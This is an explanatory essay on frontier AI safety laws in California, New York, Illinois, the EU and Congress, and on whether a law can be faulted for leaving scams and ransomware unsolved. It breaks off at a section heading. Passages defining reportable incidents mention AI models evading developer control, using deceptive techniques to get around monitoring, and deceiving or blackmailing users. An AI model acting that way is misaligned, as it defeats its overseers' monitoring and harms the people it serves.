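# Whether AI regulation can be judged by the problems it leaves unsolved

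## What frontier AI laws require and which harms they address

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Frontier AI laws place safety, disclosure, audit or reporting duties on their developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes similar duties, and a bill is pending in the US Congress.

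Critics often object that frontier AI laws are misdirected because scammers will keep robbing older people, criminals will keep locking up hospital computers, and foreign governments will keep hacking, regardless of what AI companies have to publish on their websites. The strength of this objection depends partly on which harms legislators set out to reduce. The American texts are unusually specific about those harms, giving a casualty figure, a dollar figure and a short list of ways a model might cause them.

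### Rules on developers, models and uses

Rules on developers apply to companies and can require them to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor, or not retaliate against employees who report dangers. Rules on models apply to particular systems, for instance by forbidding a system's release until it has passed certain tests. Rules on uses apply to anyone who does a certain thing with AI, and often to anyone who does it with another tool. Under fraud statutes, for example, tricking a pensioner out of her savings is the same crime whether the person uses a chatbot or a telephone.

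Frontier AI laws mostly regulate developers, and they apply when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. The usual American threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows the amount before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Most laws add a revenue or spending threshold, which spares universities and small firms the heaviest duties.

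*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and found four duties in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses its model's dangerous capabilities, and takes measures against them. The nine differ much more over which models and harms these duties cover.

### California, New York and Illinois

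California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

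SB 53 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, only to disclose whether they used one, as CSIS notes. This light touch was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for legislators, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

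Under that rationale, SB 53 is meant partly to provide information. Comparing the number of scams or break-ins before and after the law would not measure whether it does.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds. RAISE has a much shorter reporting deadline, at 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in RAISE, though most of the other frameworks have it.

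Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which the accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes as based on the California and New York laws. It goes further than they do by requiring an independent third party to audit the developer. California and New York both considered a mandatory outside check but removed it before the final text.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover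 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply and singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful large-scale manipulation of people. Europe's list is longer than California's, and CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

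The reporting duty's practical reach is less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the duty depends on one definition whose scope lawyers dispute. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. So a harm that a law was meant to address can still go unreported to the regulator.

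### The federal bill and the White House accord

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Congress has not enacted it. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two tiers. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay for an independent compliance audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also be assessed by a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

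An assessor would ask whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model could therefore pass with considerable risk remaining if its anticipated benefits were large enough.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

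### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 and the federal bill define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, there must be "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, meets all of the following conditions:

- **Scale.** The model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to property losses above $1 billion.
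- **Unity.** The harm must be one "arising from a single incident".
- **Mechanism.** The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, or evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a cyberattack or a serious crime. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft "by false pretense", which is the legal term for obtaining property by lying.

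The two texts differ on cyberattacks. SB 53 covers an attack that a model carries out largely on its own. The federal bill would also cover a model's help to human attackers developing a "cyber weapon", provided the help "is not publicly available". It excludes lawful federal government activity and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

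The bill separately lists four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident": "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the trained numbers that make up the model); "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"; "loss of control" of the model; and a model's use of "deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 has the same four headings, but incidents involving the weights or loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights in California and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not trigger SB 53's reporting duty under those headings, but it would have to be reported under the federal bill.

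The European definition of a "serious incident" has no comparable casualty threshold. It covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

### Which harms fall inside

Three harms in the public argument need defining before they can be compared with these laws. Consumer fraud is deceiving individuals to get their money or personal data, as when a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. An ordinary ransomware attack is directed by people and causes losses far below $1 billion. Foreign state hacking is intrusion into computer systems by another country's government agency or a group working for one, usually to spy,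 steal or sabotage.

| Harm | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU duties for general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Large cyberattacks | Inside; in California, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Inside | Inside, including help with cyber weapons |
| Loss of control | Inside in California and New York, and in most US frontier bills | Inside | Inside |
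| Consumer fraud | Outside, short of a catastrophe that the model causes on its own | Outside, short of large-scale manipulation | Outside, short of a catastrophe that the model causes on its own |
| Ordinary ransomware | Outside | Mostly outside; an AI-caused disruption of critical infrastructure may be reportable | Outside |
| Foreign state hacking | Inside only for theft of the model or a catastrophic attack | Inside only for theft of the model or a large attack that uses it | Inside only for theft of the model or a catastrophic attack |

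"Inside" means that the developer has a duty concerning the harm. How much of the harm the duty prevents is a separate, empirical matter.

The entries for fraud are strict because the definition includes theft by false pretense only under conditions that ordinary scams are unlikely to meet. If swindlers used a frontier model to defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. But people would be running the scheme, so it would fail the condition about human oversight, and on a natural reading it would count as 100,000 incidents rather than one. For the definition to cover the fraud, a model would have to run the whole campaign by itself, and a court would have to treat the campaign as a single incident. This is conceivable, and perhaps less far-fetched than when California's legislators wrote the clause, but it is still very different from a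 phone scam that empties one person's account.

If a ransomware gang used a model to extort $5 million from a hospital, the attack would fall outside these laws because the loss is too small and the model acted under human oversight. The federal bill's clause on cyber weapons would remove the oversight obstacle, since it covers help given to human attackers, but the loss would still be too small.

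Frontier AI laws cover state hacking only in part. Their definitions depend on what the model did, regardless of the attacker's nationality. If a foreign intelligence service used a frontier model to bring down a power grid and more than 50 people died, the event could well qualify, but quiet theft of diplomatic cables would not. The laws address state hacking most directly when the target is the model itself, because they require developers to explain how they protect their weights.

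These omissions are deliberate. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who write for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observe that the state AI bills of 2025 typically addressed one or two types of harm each rather than attempting a comprehensive code like Europe's. California covers much of what its frontier law, SB 53, leaves out in other laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the governor's account, lists separate state laws on fraud, deepfakes and cybersecurity. The governor has an interest in making the list look complete, and having a law on fraud does not mean the problem is solved. But the list suggests that California did not intend SB 53 to address scams.

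### After the elections of November 2026

The midterm elections changed the prospects for federal legislation but not, so far, the law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and favors strong rules, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 senators, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, they would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also starts from the veto but reaches the opposite conclusion, that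 Congress should settle for light rules the president might sign.

California may move sooner. On November 18 Newsom released recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would make independent audits mandatory, cut the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. They would also allow limits on using AI to design further AI. Legislators can introduce bills to enact these proposals starting December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

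The most detailed proposal from inside the industry came on November 30. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that any such law would bind. In June he had defended transparency laws as the right first step, on the ground that rules written too early risked imposing pointless paperwork and missing the real dangers; evidence from disclosure could then guide more precise rules, Amodei argued. By November he wanted the precise rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of them:

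1. Developers assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work within the companies, with access much like an employee's.
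4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.
5. Regulators hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Amodei would apply these requirements only to frontier companies, let states demand more than federal law does, and preserve civil liability. He aims to reduce risks, which he believes good choices can make very small, but writes that "We can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Some critics find this aim far too modest. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Casar and Amodei disagree about how much catastrophic risk a law should leave in place.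 Amodei does not include consumer fraud among the dangers for which he wants models tested, and a ban on superintelligent AI would leave scammers with the tools they already have.

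## The argument from unsolved problems and its logic

Written out, the objection to frontier AI laws has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fraud against older people, ransomware and foreign state hacking do serious harm.
2. A frontier AI law would leave most of that harm in place.
3. Therefore, a frontier AI law is unjustified.

Both premises are reasonable. The harms are serious, and legislators left most of them outside their definitions on purpose. But the conclusion does not follow. Someone could accept both premises and still favor the law, because neither mentions what the law would achieve or what it would cost. The critic needs a further premise, one that connects the residual harm (the harm that remains after a rule has taken effect) to a verdict on the rule. At least four could do the job:

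- All-or-nothing: a regulation is justified only if it solves every relevant problem.
- Priorities: the effort that goes into the law would do more good if it went into fighting fraud, ransomware or hacking.
- Evasion: the law will fail at its own task, because dangerous developers or users will stay beyond its reach.
- Distraction: the law will lull people into feeling safe, or draw attention and money away from other harms.

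Each produces a different argument and calls for different evidence. On the all-or-nothing premise, a single remaining scammer is enough to show that the law fails, so no research is needed. The evasion version depends on whether foreign developers, or people using models that anyone can download, would cause the same catastrophes anyway, and scams are irrelevant to it. The priorities version does concern fraud, but the critic has to show that the effort would go into fighting fraud if the AI law failed, since legislators who drop an AI bill may work on highways instead. For the distraction version, the critic has to show that passing the law would leave people worse protected than not passing it.

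Critics often mix these arguments. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, opposes Bernie Sanders's proposed federal ban on AI that surpasses the smartest humans. He argues that a ban "would not seriously address the host of issues facing AI", that China would not comply, and that talk of shutdowns gets in the way of useful discussions about cyberdefense. The ban he opposes is much stricter than a frontier AI law, and he thinks the United States still needs a federal framework for AI. But opponents of milder laws combine the same arguments, which are hard to answer until someone separates them.

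### Why the all-or-nothing premise fails

Nearly every law in force would fail under the all-or-nothing premise. Murder has been illegal since ancient times and fraud is also illegal, yet people still commit both. If the persistence of scams is a reason to reject a law about catastrophic risk, it is a stronger reason to reject the laws against scams, which are meant to prevent them.

The premise also implies that a law that completely solved one of the critic's examples would be unjustified if the others remained. A law that ended all fraud, for instance, would be unjustified because it left ransomware. Having no law would fail the same test, since it leaves every problem unsolved.

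A critic might ask only that a law solve most of a problem. This is less absurd than demanding a complete solution, but it is still the wrong kind of test because it ignores costs. Suppose a cheap law would prevent 10% of the deaths from some cause, and a ruinously expensive one would prevent 60%. A critic using this test would reject the cheap law and accept the expensive one.

It is hard to find anyone who holds the all-or-nothing premise. Raus does not, since he wants the authorities to deal with fraud and hacking by AI systems by enforcing existing laws, amended where necessary, and those laws have never stopped all fraud or hacking. Opponents of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports their complaint that the bill would not solve "more realistic, near-term problems",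 including disinformation, discrimination and job losses. But they also argued that it would damage California's competitiveness, hurt small developers who depend on openly shared models, and intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security. They would not have needed these other arguments if they had thought incompleteness alone was enough reason to reject the bill.

So it is more charitable to read the argument in one of two other ways. The critic may be using it as shorthand for the priorities version, that legislators have few days in a session and are using them on the wrong thing. Or the critic may be replying to an exaggeration. If a senator promises that a bill will make AI safe, pointing to fraud refutes that promise, but it doesn't show that the bill is a bad one.

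Supporters of SB 1047 replied that other bills could deal with other risks. This refutes the all-or-nothing premise, but it answers the priorities version less well, because the other bills may never pass. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, try to address this worry by proposing two laws side by side, one on frontier models and catastrophic risk and the other on consumer harms and automated decisions. They think a narrow focus on these two subjects could attract bipartisan support. If they are right, work on one problem could help with the other.

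### Comparing real laws with real alternatives

The economist Harold Demsetz described a more general form of the all-or-nothing mistake in a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint*. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the central passage. In what he called the "nirvana approach", an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap, and concludes that the arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz preferred to compare real arrangements with one another, using the ideal only as a standard, and choose the one that seems likely to come closest to it.

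Demsetz was answering the economist Kenneth Arrow, as Peirce explains in *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a member of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. Arrow had argued that even perfectly competitive markets would not put the best amount of money into invention, because spreading risk and passing on information are costly. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government or another body not driven by profit to finance research. Demsetz conceded that markets fall short of the ideal, but he denied that this showed whether a government agency would do better, since that depends on how real agencies behave. Peirce illustrates the error with a story from the economist George Stigler. A judge at an opera contest hears the first of two singers make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second, who has not yet sung and might be worse.

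The criticism therefore applies to both sides of the debate about AI, since either side can find fault with one option and prefer the alternative without examining it. A critic might find a gap in California's law and conclude that the state would be better off without it, and an advocate might find that AI companies police themselves badly and conclude that a regulator would do it well.

Demsetz traced the nirvana approach to three fallacies: that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that there is such a thing as a free lunch, and that people could be different. Critics who fault a frontier AI law for leaving out scams tend to commit the free-lunch fallacy, writing as if legislators could have added scams without any drawback. But a law that covered scams would have to reach banks, telephone companies and many ordinary users of AI, which would make it much larger and more contentious.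 Advocates are more prone to the fallacy about people, as when they assume that a state attorney general's office will have the staff and expertise to judge a frontier developer's safety plan.

To judge a rule fairly, we have to compare it with the baseline, meaning what would happen without it. For SB 1047, the baseline was tort law, the long-standing body of court-made rules on compensation for injuries. Kohler and Klaus point out that tort law already obliges AI companies to be reasonably careful about the harm their products might do, and that victims can sue afterwards. California was choosing between tort law alone and tort law plus mandatory safety plans, audits and state enforcement. Scammers would have carried on either way, so their persistence was no reason to prefer one option to the other.

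The all-or-nothing premise is an example of the "perfect solution fallacy", a close relative of Demsetz's error that Hazlett mentions in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"*.

A different mistake, sometimes called the fallacy of relative privation, is to dismiss one problem because a worse one exists. A doctor would make this mistake by refusing to set a broken arm because another patient had cancer. But if both patients needed the only operating room that afternoon, the cancer would be a good reason to postpone the arm. The worse problem matters when the two compete for something scarce. The priorities version can therefore be a good argument, though the all-or-nothing version never is. Proponents of the priorities version have to identify the scarce resource, which might be a committee's time, an agency's budget, or the few officials who understand the technology. People who worry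 about AI catastrophe can also commit the fallacy, for example by dismissing stolen pensions because human extinction would be far worse.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Objections of this kind are much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, sorted the standard objections to political reform since the French Revolution into three types. The futility thesis is that a reform will change only the surface of society and leave its deeper structure as it was. The perversity thesis is that the reform will push society in the opposite direction from the one intended. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, hard-won reform. Hirschman observed that opponents of a popular reform usually endorse its goal, sincerely or not, and attack the means. Critics of frontier AI laws do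 much the same, and hardly any of them say that AI-assisted bioweapons would be acceptable.

Three of the arguments in the AI debate fit his scheme fairly well. The evasion version is a futility thesis. The claim that a law lulls people into carelessness is a perversity thesis if the carelessness does more harm than the law prevents. Crowding out occurs when work on one problem takes attention, money or legal authority away from another. It becomes a jeopardy thesis if it weakens an existing protection, as it would if a state moved its fraud investigators into a new AI office.

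The priorities version does not fit. It resembles the plainer objection that a reform costs too much. Hirschman thought that objection would convince fewer people because it "involves a difficult and subjective comparison" of unlike things, which may explain why critics so often make more dramatic arguments.

Hirschman also noticed that it is difficult to argue futility and perversity at the same time, since a reform that has no effect cannot backfire. Critics who call a frontier AI law both ineffective and ruinous can avoid this contradiction only by specifying which effects they mean. A law could do nothing about catastrophic risk and still burden companies with a great deal of paperwork. It could also restrain domestic companies but not foreign ones. Raus thinks a ban on superintelligence would weaken American cyberdefense in this way while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept advancing,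 which assumes that the ban would restrain American companies.

Identifying an objection as one of Hirschman's types does not refute it, because some reforms are futile and some backfire. *The rhetoric of reaction redux (2022)*, which revisits his scheme, concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often speculation.

Hirschman came to a similar view. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take the objections seriously and described a proposal to collect child support by withholding part of an absent father's wages. Someone had circulated a memorandum listing everything that might go wrong, such as fathers pressing for abortions, taking jobs off the books, or moving to another state under a new name. All of this was conceivable, but a list of ways to evade a rule is little evidence of how many people will use them. He added that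 even where a reform has perverse effects, some of its benefit often survives. The evasion version of the argument about AI is often only a list of this kind. To support it, a critic would have to estimate leakage, the share of a rule's benefit lost when activity moves to actors or tools that the rule does not cover.

Hirschman also advised reformers to stop claiming that disaster would follow unless their proposal passed, and to stop assuming that good causes never conflict. Supporters of frontier AI laws can hardly avoid talking about disaster, since the laws are meant to prevent it, but they do have to show that a particular law would make it less likely. Saying that "other bills could tackle other risks" also comes a little close to assuming that good causes never conflict.

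### The veto of SB 1047

The most prominent official to use a version of the argument was Newsom, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, build in the ability to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care not to cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

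Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. In his view, the bill was too broad in another respect, because it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

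Newsom argued that the bill was underinclusive, the legal term for a rule that leaves out conduct causing the same harm it is meant to prevent, and that people would overestimate the protection it gave them. This differs from the all-or-nothing argument. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, each of which did not address most other risks.

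The claim about coverage soon looked stronger. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from around the time of the veto. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computation to answer each question, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

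Newsom said only that the bill "could" create a false sense of security, and he offered no evidence that Californians would misunderstand the bill or behave less carefully because of it. Even if he was right, false security would be a reason to veto the bill only if the added carelessness did more harm than the bill prevented. Otherwise, the sensible remedy would be to widen the bill or be candid about what it leaves out.

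Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the veto meant companies building a powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. This was an overstatement, since tort law still applied, but he was at least comparing the bill with its actual alternative.

Newsom's later actions make it hard to see the coverage objection as decisive. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold. If a law limited to the largest models gives a false sense of security, SB 53 should do so too. Perhaps he thought that a law mainly about disclosure was less likely to mislead people than one that promised reasonable care, or perhaps the burden on developers had mattered more to him. Bailey records that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations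 include mandatory audits and emergency shutdowns, which are close to two provisions of the bill he vetoed.

### Salib's case for imperfect laws

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for accepting a flawed law. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), he was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause disasters and that narrow laws against them are needed, but oppose each such law when it appears. He meant Kevin Frazier, who had criticized New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticized SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override state laws on AI.

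None of the objections he answers concerns scams or ransomware. Frazier thought that RAISE's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that New York's attorney general would lack resources and use them badly. He also thought that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague and that there might not be enough qualified auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had similar doubts about SB 1047 and worried that one state's view of how to balance risks might not represent the country's.

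Salib grants that these criticisms are not exactly wrong, but he objects that they would apply to any law. Every statute contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of money, and any fixed fine hurts a small firm more than a large one. An objection that counts against every possible law cannot help anyone choose between them. The complaint that a law leaves some problems unsolved also applies to every law, so Salib's reply extends to it easily, although he was not writing about it.

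Salib then makes the comparison that Demsetz recommended. The version of RAISE he assessed applied only to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions, which they could choose themselves, against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Only the attorney general could sue, for $10 million to $30 million. Salib thought this version was much better than the average AI bill, which he considers "horrible", and better on exactly the points the critics cared about.

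He argued that waiting for Congress made sense only for someone who could describe a better law and had reason to believe that Congress would pass it. He saw little sign of either. The Trump administration opposed safety rules, and the House had attached a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill. He added that one state law was not a patchwork, and that Congress could still override state laws later if they came to conflict.

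This argument is persuasive against a critic who wants a better law someday, but less so against one who thinks RAISE would do more harm than good, because a law available now is worth having only if it is beneficial. Salib assumes that the law would make disasters less likely and spends most of his effort showing that its costs are small. He also says little about the risk that a first law might settle the question for years and make a better one harder to pass. He expected instead that other states would copy a good law, as Illinois later did.

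Some of Salib's premises are also out of date. In June 2025 no American state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, and now three do. Amendments have reduced RAISE's penalties. Waiting for Congress is also a more reasonable suggestion than it was, because the FRONTIER Act is before the House. His method still works, but a critic now has to compare an additional law with the laws already in force.

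### The Carnegie case for regulating companies

Ball, one of Salib's targets, did describe a better law. Three weeks after Salib's article, the Carnegie Endowment published the paper by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, which argues that frontier AI regulation should apply mainly to large developers as companies, and much less to particular models or uses.

Their case against regulating models is that computation is an increasingly poor guide to danger, as o1-mini suggests, and is getting harder to measure. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, lawyers would have to decide whether the computation used to generate the data counts. A rule about the properties of models also would not address some risks that have little to do with any model. A company might fail to vet its employees and let a saboteur in, or let a foreign government steal its training methods.

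Ball and Ramakrishnan are just as wary of regulating uses of AI. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI played a material part in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The pair argue that the bill's definitions were so broad that a firm might have needed this paperwork to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

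They propose instead to apply the rules to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They compare this with financial regulation, where products change quickly and a failure anywhere in a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The federal bill similarly bases its tiers on revenue and AI spending. So by 2026 at least half of Salib's challenge had been answered.

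Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law for the risks that appear first, or most severely, at the companies building the most advanced AI systems. They note that identity fraud and many other harmful uses of AI are already illegal, and they allow that new laws may be needed to deal with such uses. On this view, a law for frontier developers was never meant to deal with identity fraud, so it should not be faulted for leaving that problem unsolved.

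They do hold developers responsible for one kind of fraud. If an AI system were to deceive or blackmail its own user, it would make little sense to put the duty on the user, who is the victim and cannot inspect the model. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to impersonate a grandchild, the wrongdoer is a person, and prosecutors can already charge him under an existing statute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take underinclusiveness more seriously when the conduct a law omits would cause the same harm the law is meant to prevent. They imagine a future in which many cheap models, well behind the frontier, can help people make biological weapons. Rules for a handful of large companies might then be inadequate, they say, but would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry their own dangers, which someone would have to investigate.

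This reply is sound, since a measure can be necessary without being sufficient. But it leaves open how much good the rules would do in such a world, and the authors admit they have no "very good answer" for the models the rules would miss. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. The only measure they endorse without much hesitation is heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient to AI-enabled attacks. Much of that work would presumably also hinder ransomware gangs.

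## Whether a law must reach the whole problem: what courts say

American courts usually reject the argument that a law is invalid because it addresses only part of a problem. A legislature may deal with one part now and the rest later or never. Judges are more suspicious when a law restricts or compels speech. This exception matters for frontier AI laws because requiring a company to publish a safety plan compels it to speak.

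### One step at a time

The classic case concerns advertisements on trucks. New York City let businesses advertise themselves on their own delivery vehicles but banned vehicles that carried advertising for anyone else. Railway Express sold space on the sides of its roughly 1,900 trucks in the city, and a magistrate fined it for displaying posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station. The company objected that the same poster would distract drivers just as much on the advertiser's own truck.

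In *Railway Express Agency, Inc. v. New York* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a city ban on vehicle advertising that exempted owners' advertisements for their own businesses. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that city officials might have had practical reasons to think the exempted advertisements caused less trouble. He called it immaterial that the city had left alone the more distracting displays in Times Square, because equal protection does not require that "all evils of the same genus be eradicated or none at all".

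Objecting to California's SB 53 because it doesn't address phone scams is like objecting in *Railway Express* that New York restricted advertising on trucks but not the displays in Times Square. Phone scams may do more harm, but they belong to a different category. SB 53's exemption of smaller companies from its strictest duties is harder to defend, because it applies even if their models are equally dangerous. It more closely resembles New York's exemption for trucks advertising their owners' business. A court following *Railway Express* would still probably accept the exemption if legislators could reasonably have believed that the largest developers posed a different problem.

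Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but warned that officials who can choose a few targets escape the political retribution they would face for burdening many people. He also noted that nobody claimed the forbidden advertisements were more distracting than the permitted ones. He voted to uphold the rule only because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling the space to others. His warning applies to frontier AI laws, which bind very few companies, although those companies can defend themselves politically much better than most small groups can.

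Jackson also pointed out that when a court strikes down a rule for treating people unequally, the government can still pass a broader one. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants less regulation, because if leaving out other dangerous developers made SB 53 unconstitutional, California could respond by including them.

Six years later the Court went further in a case about an Oklahoma law. The law barred opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an optometrist or an eye doctor, but it exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses. A lower court thought the requirement unreasonable because an optician with ordinary skill could measure a lens without a prescription, and it also objected to the exemption.

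In *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma eyewear law that exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses. Douglas, again writing for the Court, said that reform "may take one step at a time", addressing the part of the problem that seems most acute to legislators. He suggested that the ready-to-wear business might be small in Oklahoma or might raise different problems, and he did not require the state to prove either.

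Douglas admitted that the law might impose "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases". He wrote that it was the legislature's job to weigh the law's advantages against its disadvantages, and that people who disliked the result should go to the polls. The American Optometric Association, whose members stood to gain from a rule that sent customers to them for prescriptions, had argued for the law, and a guild of opticians had opposed it.

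So if a court upheld SB 53 under this test, it would have found only that a reasonable legislator could have voted for it, not that the law was wise. The step-by-step rule is also weaker evidence against the all-or-nothing premise than it may look. Judges adopted it because they did not think it was their place to weigh a law's advantages and disadvantages, not because they had concluded that partial laws are usually worth having. A loss in court wouldn't show whether the law was good policy either, since a useful law can still violate someone's rights.

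### Agencies and partial remedies

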